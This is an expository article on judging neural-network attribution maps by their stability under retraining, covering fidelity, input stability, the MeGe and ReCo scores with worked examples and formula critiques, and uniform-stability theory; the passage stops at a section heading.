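# Judging neural network attribution maps by their stability under retraining

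## Attribution maps and what it means for them to be stable

An attribution map, often called a saliency map, scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a neural network's output. When the input is a photograph, every pixel gets a score, and software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture. An attribution method computes the map from a trained network and an input. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the past decade, and two methods often give quite different maps for the same photograph, so researchers need ways to judge a map. One way, which comes from learning theory, is to retrain the network on slightly different data, compute the map for the same photograph again, and see how much it changes.

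*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) includes a typical example. It uses a ResNet, a common image classifier design, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network takes a 224 × 224 pixel picture and computes one number, the logit, for each class, then turns the logits into probabilities. For one photograph of a dog, the top class was "bull mastiff", with a probability of 0.73. An attribution map for that prediction is a grid of 50,176 scores, one for each pixel. If the pixels around the muzzle score high and the background scores low, the map attributes the bull mastiff logit mainly to the muzzle and hardly at all to the background.

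In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) objects that attribution maps show where the evidence lies but not what it is. If a map highlights a muzzle, the model could be responding to its shape, its colour or the texture of the fur.

### Why there is usually no correct map to compare with

Nobody can check an attribution map just by looking at the photograph, as anyone who knows dogs can check the label "bull mastiff". An outline drawn around the dog would show where the dog is, but if the network relies on leashes and lawns, a correct map should fall outside that outline. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the retraining scores MeGe and ReCo, lists the difficulty of obtaining objective ground truth among the reasons that evaluating maps is still an open problem. *Provably Better Explanations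 with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) names the same obstacle. Such ground truth is available only in artificial set-ups, where a researcher builds the data so that only certain pixels can matter.

The question "how much did this pixel matter?" has no single answer until we choose a reference point to compare the input with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a two-feature example in which two different attributions are both correct. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. Compared with the reference point (0, 0), where the output is 0, the features get ½ of the credit each, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. Compared with (1, 0), where the output is also 0, $x_2$ gets all the credit because it is the only feature that changed.

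A plausible appearance is also weak evidence that a map is accurate. Guided backpropagation is an older method that produces crisp, convincing outlines. Sarpong and Commey report that when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random values, the method still produced maps that looked similar to the originals.

### Seven attribution methods

The methods that recur in the work on retraining are the seven that Fel and colleagues tested. In the formulas, $f_c(x)$ is the logit for class $c$, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry.

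Saliency is the simplest. It takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the input, meaning the rate at which the logit changes when each pixel changes a little, and drops the sign:

$$\phi^{\text{Sal}} = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

A pixel can matter a great deal and still score near zero if the logit has levelled off at that point. This is usually called gradient saturation.

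Gradient times Input multiplies the gradient by the pixel values:

$$\phi^{\text{GI}} = x \odot \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Fel and colleagues multiply each pixel's value by the absolute value of the gradient, while Sarpong and Commey multiply it by the signed gradient. In both versions, a pixel with value zero, normally a black one, scores zero regardless of how the network uses it, and some of the picture itself shows through in the map.

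Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x_0$, often all black, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\phi^{\text{IG}} = (x - x_0) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x_0 + \alpha (x - x_0)\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to exactly $f_c(x) - f_c(x_0)$, a property called completeness. How the total splits among the pixels depends on the baseline, as in the two-feature example.

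SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image many times over and averages the gradients:

$$\phi^{\text{SG}} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[\frac{\partial f_c(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x}\right]$$

Fel and colleagues used 60 noisy copies with a noise level $\sigma$ of 0.2. Some versions average the absolute gradients instead of the signed ones. The signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network's function, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the absolute average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

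Grad-CAM starts from the inside of the network and works only for convolutional ones. Such a network turns the image into a stack of small grids, the feature maps, each of which holds the strength of one learned pattern at each location. For every feature map $A^{(k)}$ in the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the logit over the map's cells. It uses that average $\alpha_c^{(k)}$ as a weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

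$$\phi^{\text{GC}} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_c^{(k)} A^{(k)}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM++ keeps this scheme but computes each weight as a weighted sum of only the positive derivatives, rather than a plain average. It multiplies each cell's positive derivative by a ratio built from the second and third derivatives of the logit.

RISE needs no gradients at all and treats the network as a black box. It hides random parts of the image, records the logit, and gives each pixel roughly the average logit over the runs in which that pixel stayed visible. With $N$ random masks $m_i$ and an average mask value of $\mathbb{E}[m]$:

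$$\phi^{\text{RISE}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[m]\, N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot m_i)\, m_i$$

Fel and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image on ImageNet and 1,000 on datasets of smaller images.

Saliency, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad compute a separate derivative for every pixel, so their maps are fine-grained and often speckled. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ give coarse maps because the last feature maps in a standard ResNet measure 7 × 7 cells, and interpolation stretches those 49 numbers to the size of the image. RISE also produces smooth maps, because its masks are small grids enlarged in the same way. This difference matters for any comparison of stability, because neighbouring pixels in an enlarged map have nearly the same score. The order of all 50,176 pixels in a Grad-CAM map depends on a few dozen values, so much less of the map can change at random.

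### Fidelity

Fidelity, often called "faithfulness", is how well an attribution map reflects what the network used to produce its output. Researchers have no correct map to compare with, so they check whether erasing pixels with high scores lowers the logit more than erasing pixels with low scores, as it should if the map is right.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, turned this into a number, now often written μ-fidelity. Pick at random a set $S$ of $k$ pixels and overwrite them with a baseline value, such as black. Note the sum of the map's scores over the set, and note how far the output dropped. Repeat with many random sets of the same size. μ-fidelity is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the sums and the drops:

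$$\mu F = \operatorname{Corr}_{|S| = k}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \text{baseline}})\right)$$

In a linear network, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, blacking out the pixels in $S$ lowers the output by exactly $\sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i$. The signed form of Gradient times Input gives pixel $i$ the score $w_i x_i$, so the summed scores equal the drops in output and μ-fidelity is 1. Real networks are not linear, and their correlation falls below 1 by an amount that depends on the attribution method. Fel and colleagues blacked out 15 per cent of the image at a time, or about 7,500 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, and averaged the correlation over 10,000 test images.

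μ-fidelity depends on these settings. Bhatt, Weller and Moura found that it rose with the size of the set until the set was large enough to hold all the informative features, so values from different set sizes are not comparable. The baseline can also bias the result. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a test that blacks out pixels may favour a method that itself uses a black baseline. μ-fidelity is undefined for a map with the same score everywhere, because the map's sums never vary and, under the definition in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the correlation exists only when both quantities vary.

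Fidelity also has a limit that no choice of settings removes. It relates a map to one network, good or bad, and Fel and colleagues observe that a method could reach high fidelity on a network that predicts at random. They turned to retraining because they wanted a measure that also accounted for how well the network predicts.

### Input stability

"Stability" has several meanings in this field, and papers name them inconsistently. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) found no consensus on what to call even the most common of them. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that what one paper calls robustness, another may call stability or even fidelity. The meanings are best distinguished by what changed between the two maps being compared: the input, the random draws inside the attribution method, or the network.

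Input stability is how little the map changes when someone perturbs the input slightly and leaves the network alone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure it with a local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the input within a small ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

A low value means a stable map. The measure is local because nobody expects two very different photographs to have similar maps. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use the same measure with the explicit condition that $x$ and $x'$ have the same predicted class.

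The bull mastiff example comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who searched for the small perturbation that would change the dog's Saliency map the most. A person can barely tell the resulting picture from the original, and the probability of "bull mastiff" only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map looked remarkably different. This is a worst case, and the search took so much computation that they ran it on only a few images of this size. On handwritten digits, they also added random noise, and the maps of several methods still changed considerably while the predicted probability hardly moved.

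The ratio has a practical defect. Most networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so their gradients jump. For the function $\max(0, x)$ the gradient is 0 just below zero and 1 just above it. Two inputs on either side can lie as close together as one likes, and the ratio has no upper limit. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, therefore drop the denominator. Their max-sensitivity is simply the largest change in the map within the ball:

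$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

For $\max(0, x)$ this can never exceed 1, and random sampling gives a workable estimate. Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed average sensitivity, which replaces the maximum with the mean over random perturbations. The two measures can differ widely. If 99 perturbations move a map by 0.01 and one moves it by 1, the average sensitivity is about 0.02 and the max-sensitivity is 1. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) recommends monitoring the maximum where the stakes are high, since an acceptable average can hide one bad case.

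It is less clear how much input stability is desirable. Yeh and colleagues discuss the objection that some sensitivity is natural, because the network itself is sensitive, and that reducing it may make the map less faithful to the network. In the extreme, the map would be the same for every input, which is perfectly stable but uninformative. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a map should change between two similar inputs if the network processes them differently inside, even when the predicted class stays the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say the answer depends on the map's purpose. An engineer debugging a network wants the map to show every influence on the output, including unstable ones, whereas someone who wants to learn about what the images show wants only the features the network uses consistently.

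### Rerun stability

SmoothGrad uses random noise and RISE uses random masks, so running either method twice on the same network and photograph gives two slightly different maps. Rerun stability is how similar the two maps are. The other five methods use no randomness, so they return the same map every time, apart from rounding errors.

The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error in a RISE map takes four times as many masks. When a researcher compares the RISE maps of a network and its retrained version, part of the difference therefore comes from the masks rather than the networks. Maps can also change when the second run uses different settings, such as another noise level or baseline. Subhash and colleagues treat this as a separate property, and cite work by Bansal and colleagues that found maps to be highly sensitive to such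 choices.

### Retraining stability

Retraining stability is how little the attribution map for a fixed input changes when the network is a new one, trained by the same procedure on somewhat different data or from another random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples). It is the subject here. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are two such networks, the quantity of interest is a distance between their maps for the same photograph,

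$$\delta_x^{(i,j)} = d\big(\phi_x^{(i)}, \phi_x^{(j)}\big)$$

and the smaller it is, the more stable the map. Both networks may label the dog correctly and have almost the same accuracy overall, yet their weights will differ throughout.

The idea comes from algorithmic stability, the property of a learning algorithm whose output changes little when its training data change slightly. Learning theory has exact definitions of it, such as uniform stability. Fel and colleagues apply it to attribution maps, assuming that a good map for a photograph should not depend on whether that photograph was in the training set. If the map changes little when the photograph is left out, other examples presumably also support the evidence it highlights. They distinguish this property from input stability. A map may barely react to noise in the image and still look different for every newly trained network.

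Retraining stability is harder to interpret than the other two because a low score has two possible causes. The attribution method may be erratic, so that small, irrelevant differences in the weights change the map substantially. Or the two networks may really rely on different pixels, in which case a map with high fidelity has to change. Subhash and colleagues say more generally that a different model is bound to yield a different explanation. When Adebayo and colleagues swapped a trained network for one with random weights, they counted a large change in the map as a success for the method. In retraining experiments, a small change counts as a success, on the assumption that two well-trained networks have learned much the same thing.

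### Comparing two maps by rank

All of this needs a way to say how far apart two maps are. Raw differences between scores are awkward, since a network whose logits are twice as large also has gradients twice as large, even if it uses the pixels in exactly the same way. The most common answer is the Spearman rank correlation, which ignores the size of the scores and compares only their order. Rank the $K$ pixels of each map from highest to lowest score, take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each pixel, and compute

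$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose that an image has four pixels and that two networks give these maps:

| Pixel | Score, network 1 | Rank | Score, network 2 | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| Top right | 0.50 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.10 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

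The squared differences add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. Identical orders give 1. If the second network had ranked the pixels 4, 3, 2, 1, the squared differences would add up to 20 and $\rho$ would be −1. An order of 2, 4, 1, 3 gives a sum of 10 and a correlation of 0. The short formula assumes that no two pixels tie, but Grad-CAM maps often contain many zeros. For those maps, the software gives tied pixels their average rank and computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

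Fel and colleagues turn the correlation into a distance by taking one minus its absolute value, so the two maps in the table are 0.2 apart. Because of the absolute value, a completely reversed map has a distance of 0, the same as an identical one. For scale, Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. When the network stayed fixed and only the method changed, the median rank correlation between two maps of the same prediction was below 0.5.

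## How the MeGe and ReCo scores are computed

Comparing two networks' attribution maps for the same photograph gives one distance. MeGe and ReCo each summarize many such distances in one number. MeGe (mean generalizability) is high when networks that classify a photograph correctly also have similar maps for it. ReCo (relative consistency) is high when maps are further apart if only one of the two networks is right than if both are. Both scores describe an attribution method in combination with a network design, a training procedure and a dataset, rather than an individual map. Fel and colleagues published the scores in January 2022 at WACV, a computer vision conference, after circulating preprints from 2020 on.

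### Cross-training

The direct way to find out whether a map depends on one training photograph is to remove that photograph, train again and compare. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has 50,000 training images, so testing all of them this way would take 50,000 extra networks. Fel and colleagues use a relaxed version that removes the photographs in blocks:

1. Split the $m$ examples in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ at random into $k$ folds of equal size, $\mathcal{V}_1, \dots, \mathcal{V}_k$.
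2. Train $k$ networks with the same learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$, each without one fold, so that $f_i = \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{V}_i)$.
3. Compute the map of every example under every network, $\phi_x^{(i)} = \Phi(f_i, x)$, where $\Phi$ is the attribution method.
4. For each example $x$ in fold $\mathcal{V}_i$, measure the distance between the map from $f_i$, which never saw $x$, and the map from each of the other $k-1$ networks, which all trained on it.
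5. Sort the distances by whether the two networks classified $x$ correctly.

Each photograph belongs to one fold, so exactly one of the five networks did not train on it. The five networks form ten pairs, but only the four that include that network count for the photograph. Fel and colleagues leave out the other six because two networks that have both fitted the same photograph may give the same map trivially, especially if they overfit. For 50,000 photographs, that makes 200,000 distances.

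Step 5 produces the two sets on which everything else rests. If $y$ is the correct label, the agreement set and the disagreement set are

$$\mathcal{S}^{=} = \{\delta_x^{(i,j)} : f_i(x) = y \text{ and } f_j(x) = y\}$$

$$\mathcal{S}^{\neq} = \{\delta_x^{(i,j)} : \text{exactly one of } f_i(x),\, f_j(x) \text{ equals } y\}$$

The procedure drops a pair if both networks are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Suppose a photograph of a dog is in fold 3. If all five networks recognise the dog, the photograph adds four distances to the agreement set. If only network 3 gets it wrong, all four distances go to the disagreement set, because network 3 is in every pair. Distances from the same photograph are therefore not independent, so 200,000 distances carry less information than 200,000 independent measurements would.

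Fel and colleagues assume that the $k$ networks are about equally accurate, and in their experiments they made sure that the networks had similar test accuracy. Otherwise, a poorly trained network's mistakes would fill the disagreement set.

The number of folds also affects the distances. With five folds, each network trains on 80 per cent of the data, and any two networks share three quarters of their training examples. With two folds, they share none. A score from two folds therefore measures the effect of a much larger change in the data and is not comparable with a score from five or ten.

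The notation also treats $\mathcal{A}$ as deterministic, so that the same data always give the same network. But ordinary training starts from random weights, and if each fold gets its own random seed, the distances include the effects of both the seed and the data.

Finally, an attribution map explains the logit of one class, but the notation $\Phi(f_i, x)$ does not name the class. This does not matter in the agreement set, where both networks predict the correct label. In the disagreement set, one network may predict "bull mastiff" and the other "boxer". If each map explains its own network's prediction, the two maps refer to different logits and could differ even if the networks were identical inside.

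### Why each comparison stays within one image

Fel and colleagues started from a broader idea than retraining stability, that a good explanation should hold for many examples. If a network recognises pandas by the black fur around the eyes, the maps for all correctly classified pandas should highlight that fur. The obvious test would be to measure the distance between the maps of different pandas.

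That test fails because a map records positions. If two pandas sit at opposite ends of their photographs, two maps that both highlight the eyes will have no highlighted pixels in common. Differences in size and viewing angle cause the same problem. Conversely, two maps can highlight the same pixels even though those pixels show an eye in one photograph and bamboo in the other.

MeGe compares maps of the same photograph, so differences between the maps can't come from a change in the panda's position. But this makes stability under retraining only a proxy for support from other examples, because MeGe doesn't measure whether the maps of two different pandas highlight the same body part. The proxy is reasonable, since a network that wasn't trained on this panda can only have learned about eye patches from other pandas.

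The second error also remains with a single photograph, because a map shows only where the evidence is. If one network responds to the colour of the eye patch and another to its shape, the distance between their maps can be small.

### Choosing the distance

Fel and colleagues considered five alternatives before choosing the Spearman distance, $1 - |\rho|$. The $\ell_1$ distance sums the absolute differences between the two maps' scores at each pixel, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance. SSIM (the structural similarity index), a measure of image quality, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The Dice score measures the overlap between two highlighted areas as twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas. The Wasserstein distance treats each map as a heap of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other.

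Fel and colleagues ran two checks on all six distance measures. In the first, they moved a spot of high scores across an otherwise empty 32 × 32 pixel map, from a left corner to a right corner in 100 steps, and the distance from the starting map should grow with every step. In the second, they added random noise of increasing strength to an image, 50 times at each strength, and the distance from the clean image should grow with the noise. All six measures passed both checks, although SSIM and $\ell_2$ varied more between repetitions under noise. The Dice score was unstable when the highlighted areas were small, and the Wasserstein distance took a lot of computation. Fel and colleagues chose the Spearman correlation largely to stay in line with earlier work.

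The checks are easy to pass, because a measure only has to rise steadily when an image is compared with altered copies of itself. They do not establish how far apart two networks' maps should be when the networks use the same evidence, which is what MeGe and ReCo need.

Rank correlation also doesn't account for how close pixels are to each other. If a speckled Saliency map shifts sideways by one pixel, its high and low scores no longer line up with those of the original, and the correlation can drop almost as far as it would for an unrelated map. The Wasserstein distance between the two maps would be small. A smooth Grad-CAM map keeps nearly the same pixel ranking after a one-pixel shift, so the choice of distance favours smooth maps to some extent before any network has been retrained.

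The absolute value gives reversed maps a distance of 0, which matters for methods with signed scores, such as Integrated Gradients. If a patch of fur raises one network's score for "dog" and lowers another's, their maps for "dog" could be nearly opposite and still count as almost identical.

### MeGe

MeGe uses only the agreement set. It takes the average distance, adds one and inverts the result, so that small distances give a high score:

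$$\text{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^{=}|} \sum_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}^{=}} \delta\right)^{-1}$$

Take a toy case in which cross-training has left ten distances:

| Set | Distances |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.60 |
| Disagreement | 0.22, 0.70 |

The eight agreement distances add up to 2.15, so their average is 0.269 and MeGe is 1/(1 + 0.269), or 0.79. An average distance of 0 gives a MeGe of 1. Averages of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 give 0.91, 0.80 and 0.67.

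An absolute correlation cannot be negative, so neither the Spearman distance nor its average can exceed 1, and MeGe cannot fall below 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Unrelated maps score close to this minimum, so a MeGe of about 0.5 means that the two networks' maps have nothing in common. For example, the absolute correlation between two maps of 32 × 32 independent random scores averages about 0.025, which gives a MeGe of 0.51.

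Some reported values fall below the floor. For ordinary ResNet-18 networks, Fel and colleagues report a MeGe of 0.36 for SmoothGrad on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. By the formula, this implies an average distance of 1.78. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Saliency and Gradient times Input all score between 0.40 and 0.42. The lowest value in their tables is 0.039, which implies an average distance of almost 25. It is for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) after they had added random noise to 30 per cent of the network's layers.

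Leaving out the absolute value would not close the gap. The distance $1 - \rho$ can reach 2, which lowers the floor to one third, and 0.039 is still far below that. The documentation of the released software does not settle the matter. DEEL's *API*, which describes the metrics in the software library Xplique, lists MeGe as available and promises documentation for it, but gives no formula and no distance. ReCo does not appear there at all. (DEEL is the research project within which Fel and colleagues did this work.)

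Therefore, either the stated distance or the stated formula differs from the one used to produce the tables. The ranking of the attribution methods may well be unaffected, since any score that falls as the average distance grows would rank them the same way. But readers cannot convert a reported MeGe of 0.72 into an average rank correlation, or safely compare it with a score from a new implementation that follows the printed formula.

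### ReCo and the two sets of distances

The reasoning behind ReCo borrows from logic, where a statement and its negation cannot both be true. If one network calls a photograph a dog and another calls it something else, the same map should not explain both answers:

$$f_i(x) \neq f_j(x) \implies \phi_x^{(i)} \neq \phi_x^{(j)}$$

Two maps computed from different networks are practically never identical, so this condition needs a standard for how different they must be. Fel and colleagues take the standard from the agreement set, so the maps of a disagreement pair should be further apart than maps usually are when both networks are right.

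Fel and colleagues rejected the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance as measures of the gap between the two sets. Both compare whole distributions, but neither takes account of which set has the larger distances. For example, if every agreement distance is 0.2 and every disagreement distance is 0.7, the Wasserstein distance between the sets is 0.5. It is still 0.5 if the values are swapped, so that the maps are far apart when both networks are right and close together when one is wrong.

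The KL divergence has the same defect. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_1, \mu_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, it reduces to

$$\text{KL} = \frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The means enter the formula only through their squared difference, so the result doesn't depend on which mean is larger. Means of 0.2 and 0.7, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, give 12.5. Means of 0.8 and 0.3 with the same standard deviations also give 12.5, although a good attribution method should produce the first pair and the second is the reverse.

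ReCo instead treats the problem as one of classification. Choose a threshold $\gamma$, guess that every distance up to $\gamma$ comes from the agreement set and every larger one from the disagreement set, and see how good the guesses are. The score belongs to the best threshold. For a given threshold, let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of agreement and disagreement distances up to $\gamma$, and $a'$ and $b'$ the numbers above it. With $\mathcal{S}$ for the two sets together, the definitions amount to

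$$\text{TPR}(\gamma) = \frac{a}{a + b} \qquad \text{TNR}(\gamma) = \frac{b'}{a' + b'}$$

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma \in \mathcal{S}} \; \text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1$$

A score of 1 means that some threshold separates the two sets perfectly.

### A mismatch between the names and the formulas

Fel and colleagues describe ReCo as a measure that maximises balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), but the fractions printed for TPR and TNR are different quantities. The true positive rate is the share of all agreement distances that fall below the threshold, so its denominator should be the size of the agreement set. The printed denominator is the number of distances from either set that fall below the threshold, which makes the fraction a positive predictive value, the share of "agreement" guesses that are correct. The printed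 TNR is likewise a negative predictive value.

The toy case shows how much this matters. The last two columns of the table give the score at each threshold, first with the printed fractions and then with the ordinary rates:

| Threshold | Agreement distances up to it | Disagreement distances above it | Score, printed formula | Score, ordinary rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
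| 0.15 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.22 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | undefined | 0.00 |

At a threshold of 0.60, eight of the nine distances at or below the threshold come from the agreement set, so the printed TPR is 8/9. The only distance above it comes from the disagreement set, so the printed TNR is 1/1. ReCo is therefore 8/9 + 1 − 1 = 0.89. The ordinary TPR is 8/8, because all eight agreement distances lie at or below the threshold, and the ordinary TNR is 1/2, because only one of the two disagreement distances lies above it. With these rates, the score is 1 + ½ − 1 = 0.50. No other threshold gives a higher score.

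The printed formula gives a high score here because of one distance, 0.70. Whenever the single largest distance belongs to the disagreement set, a threshold just below it makes the printed TNR equal to 1, so ReCo is at least the agreement set's share of all distances. If that share is 78 per cent, one unusual photograph could raise the score to 0.78 or more even when there are 200,000 distances, whereas with ordinary rates a single distance among so many has almost no effect.

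The reported scores are weak evidence that Fel and colleagues used ordinary rates rather than the printed formula. With ordinary rates, ReCo cannot be negative, because a threshold at the largest distance always gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The printed formula can give negative scores. If the agreement distances were 0.5 and 0.6 and the disagreement distances 0.1 and 0.2, its highest value would be −0.67. The tables contain several scores of exactly 0.0, for example for Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input on CIFAR-10 when 30 per cent of the training labels were wrong. Ordinary rates would be expected to produce such zeros when the two sets of distances are badly separated, but software that rounds negative scores up to zero could produce them too, so the tables do not show for certain which version was used.

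### Does ReCo depend on accuracy?

Fel and colleagues present ReCo as a score that can be interpreted independently of the networks' accuracy. This is largely right with ordinary rates, because each rate is computed from only one set, and enlarging that set without changing the spread of its distances doesn't change the rate. It is wrong with the printed fractions, because both denominators mix the two sets.

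In the toy case, suppose that the networks make more mistakes and each disagreement distance now occurs four times, giving eight in each set. The spread of distances within each set does not change. The ordinary score stays at 0.50, but the printed score falls from 0.89 to 0.67.

Accuracy largely determines the sizes of the two sets. If networks classify all of their own training images correctly, a pair falls in the disagreement set exactly when the network that was not trained on the photograph misclassifies it, so the set's share of pairs equals the error rate on unseen images. Fel and colleagues report accuracies of about 78 per cent on CIFAR-10, 92 per cent on Fashion-MNIST and 95 per cent on EuroSAT. With ordinary rates, a threshold that has 80 per cent of the agreement distances below it and 80 per cent of the disagreement distances above it scores 0.60 on every dataset. With the printed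 fractions and these accuracies, the same threshold scores 0.46 on CIFAR-10, 0.24 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.16 on EuroSAT.

Higher accuracy raised the score from the printed formula in the toy case but lowered it here, so no simple correction would help. If the printed formula did produce the tables, a difference in ReCo between two datasets, or between a well-trained network and a damaged one, could reflect accuracy as much as the maps. Comparing attribution methods on the same set of networks is safer, because the sorting depends only on what the networks predict and every method therefore has the same number of distances in each set.

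Even with ordinary rates, ReCo can still depend partly on accuracy. A weak network misclassifies many easy photographs, while a strong one fails mainly on hard or odd ones. The disagreement set therefore contains different photographs depending on the network's accuracy, and this alone may make their maps more or less stable.

### The area-based variant

ReCo uses only the best threshold and ignores how the others perform. Fel and colleagues also describe a version that averages over all of them:

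$$\text{ReCo}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{\gamma \in \mathcal{S}} \big(\text{TPR}(\gamma) + \text{TNR}(\gamma) - 1\big)$$

They observed similar results with it. An earlier version uses an integral over the thresholds instead of the average, which explains the name AUC (area under the curve).

If no two distances are equal, the variant with ordinary rates is the probability that a randomly drawn agreement distance is smaller than a randomly drawn disagreement distance, minus one half. It ranges from −0.5, when every agreement distance is larger than every disagreement distance, to 0.5, when every agreement distance is smaller, so its values are not on the same scale as those of ReCo. In the toy case, the agreement distance is smaller in 12 of the 16 possible draws, which would give 0.25, but the repeated 0.20 raises the average slightly to 0.26.

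## What learning theory says about stable explanations

The reasoning behind MeGe comes from a result about predictions. If a learning algorithm's output barely depends on any single training example, its error on new data must be close to its error on the training data. A few theorems cover related quantities for attribution maps, but none of those described here covers MeGe itself.

### Uniform stability

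The standard definition comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. A learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ takes a training set $S$ of $m$ examples and returns a function $\mathcal{A}_S$. The loss $\ell(\mathcal{A}_S, z)$ measures how wrong that function is on an example $z$, on a scale from 0 to $M$. Let $S^{\setminus i}$ be the training set without its $i$-th example. The algorithm has uniform stability $\beta$ if

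$$\left|\ell(\mathcal{A}_S, z) - \ell(\mathcal{A}_{S^{\setminus i}}, z)\right| \le \beta \quad \text{for every } S, \text{ every } i \text{ and every } z$$

This is a strict condition, because one odd training set with one influential example is enough to break it.

Let $R$ be the expected loss on new examples and $R_{\text{emp}}$ the average loss on the training examples. For an algorithm with uniform stability $\beta$, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random choice of training set:

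$$R \le R_{\text{emp}} + 2\beta + (4m\beta + M)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With $m = 50{,}000$ examples, losses between 0 and 1, and $\delta = 0.05$, the 2002 bound puts the expected loss on new data at most 0.027 above the training loss if $\beta = 1/m$. If $\beta = 1/\sqrt{m}$, about 0.0045, the bound allows a gap of 4.9, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. The bound therefore needs $\beta$ to shrink about as fast as $1/m$. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) points out that many common settings don't meet this requirement. In *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, Feldman and Vondrák (2019) trace the problem to an extra factor of $\sqrt{m}$ in the 2002 bound and prove a sharper bound.

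The proof compares two networks, one trained on the original training set and one trained after replacing a single photograph with a new one from the same source. The new photograph's loss is a test loss under the first network and a training loss under the second. Since both photographs come from the same source, the average difference between these two losses equals the average gap between test loss and training loss. Removing the old photograph changes the loss by at most $\beta$, and adding the new one changes it by at most $\beta$ again, so the average gap is at most $2\beta$.

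The gap could still be much larger for an unlucky training set. Bousquet and Elisseeff address this with McDiarmid's inequality. By this inequality, a quantity that depends on many independent examples, but only slightly on each, is rarely far from its average. Replacing one example changes the gap by at most $4\beta + M/m$, which gives the square-root term in the bound.

Regularized methods, which add a penalty for complicated functions to the training loss, often meet the condition. For a broad family of them, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that $\beta$ is at most a constant divided by $\lambda m$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Methods that only minimize the training error are not stable in this sense, so training a deep network until it fits all its training images may not be stable either.

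### How much of this carries over to MeGe

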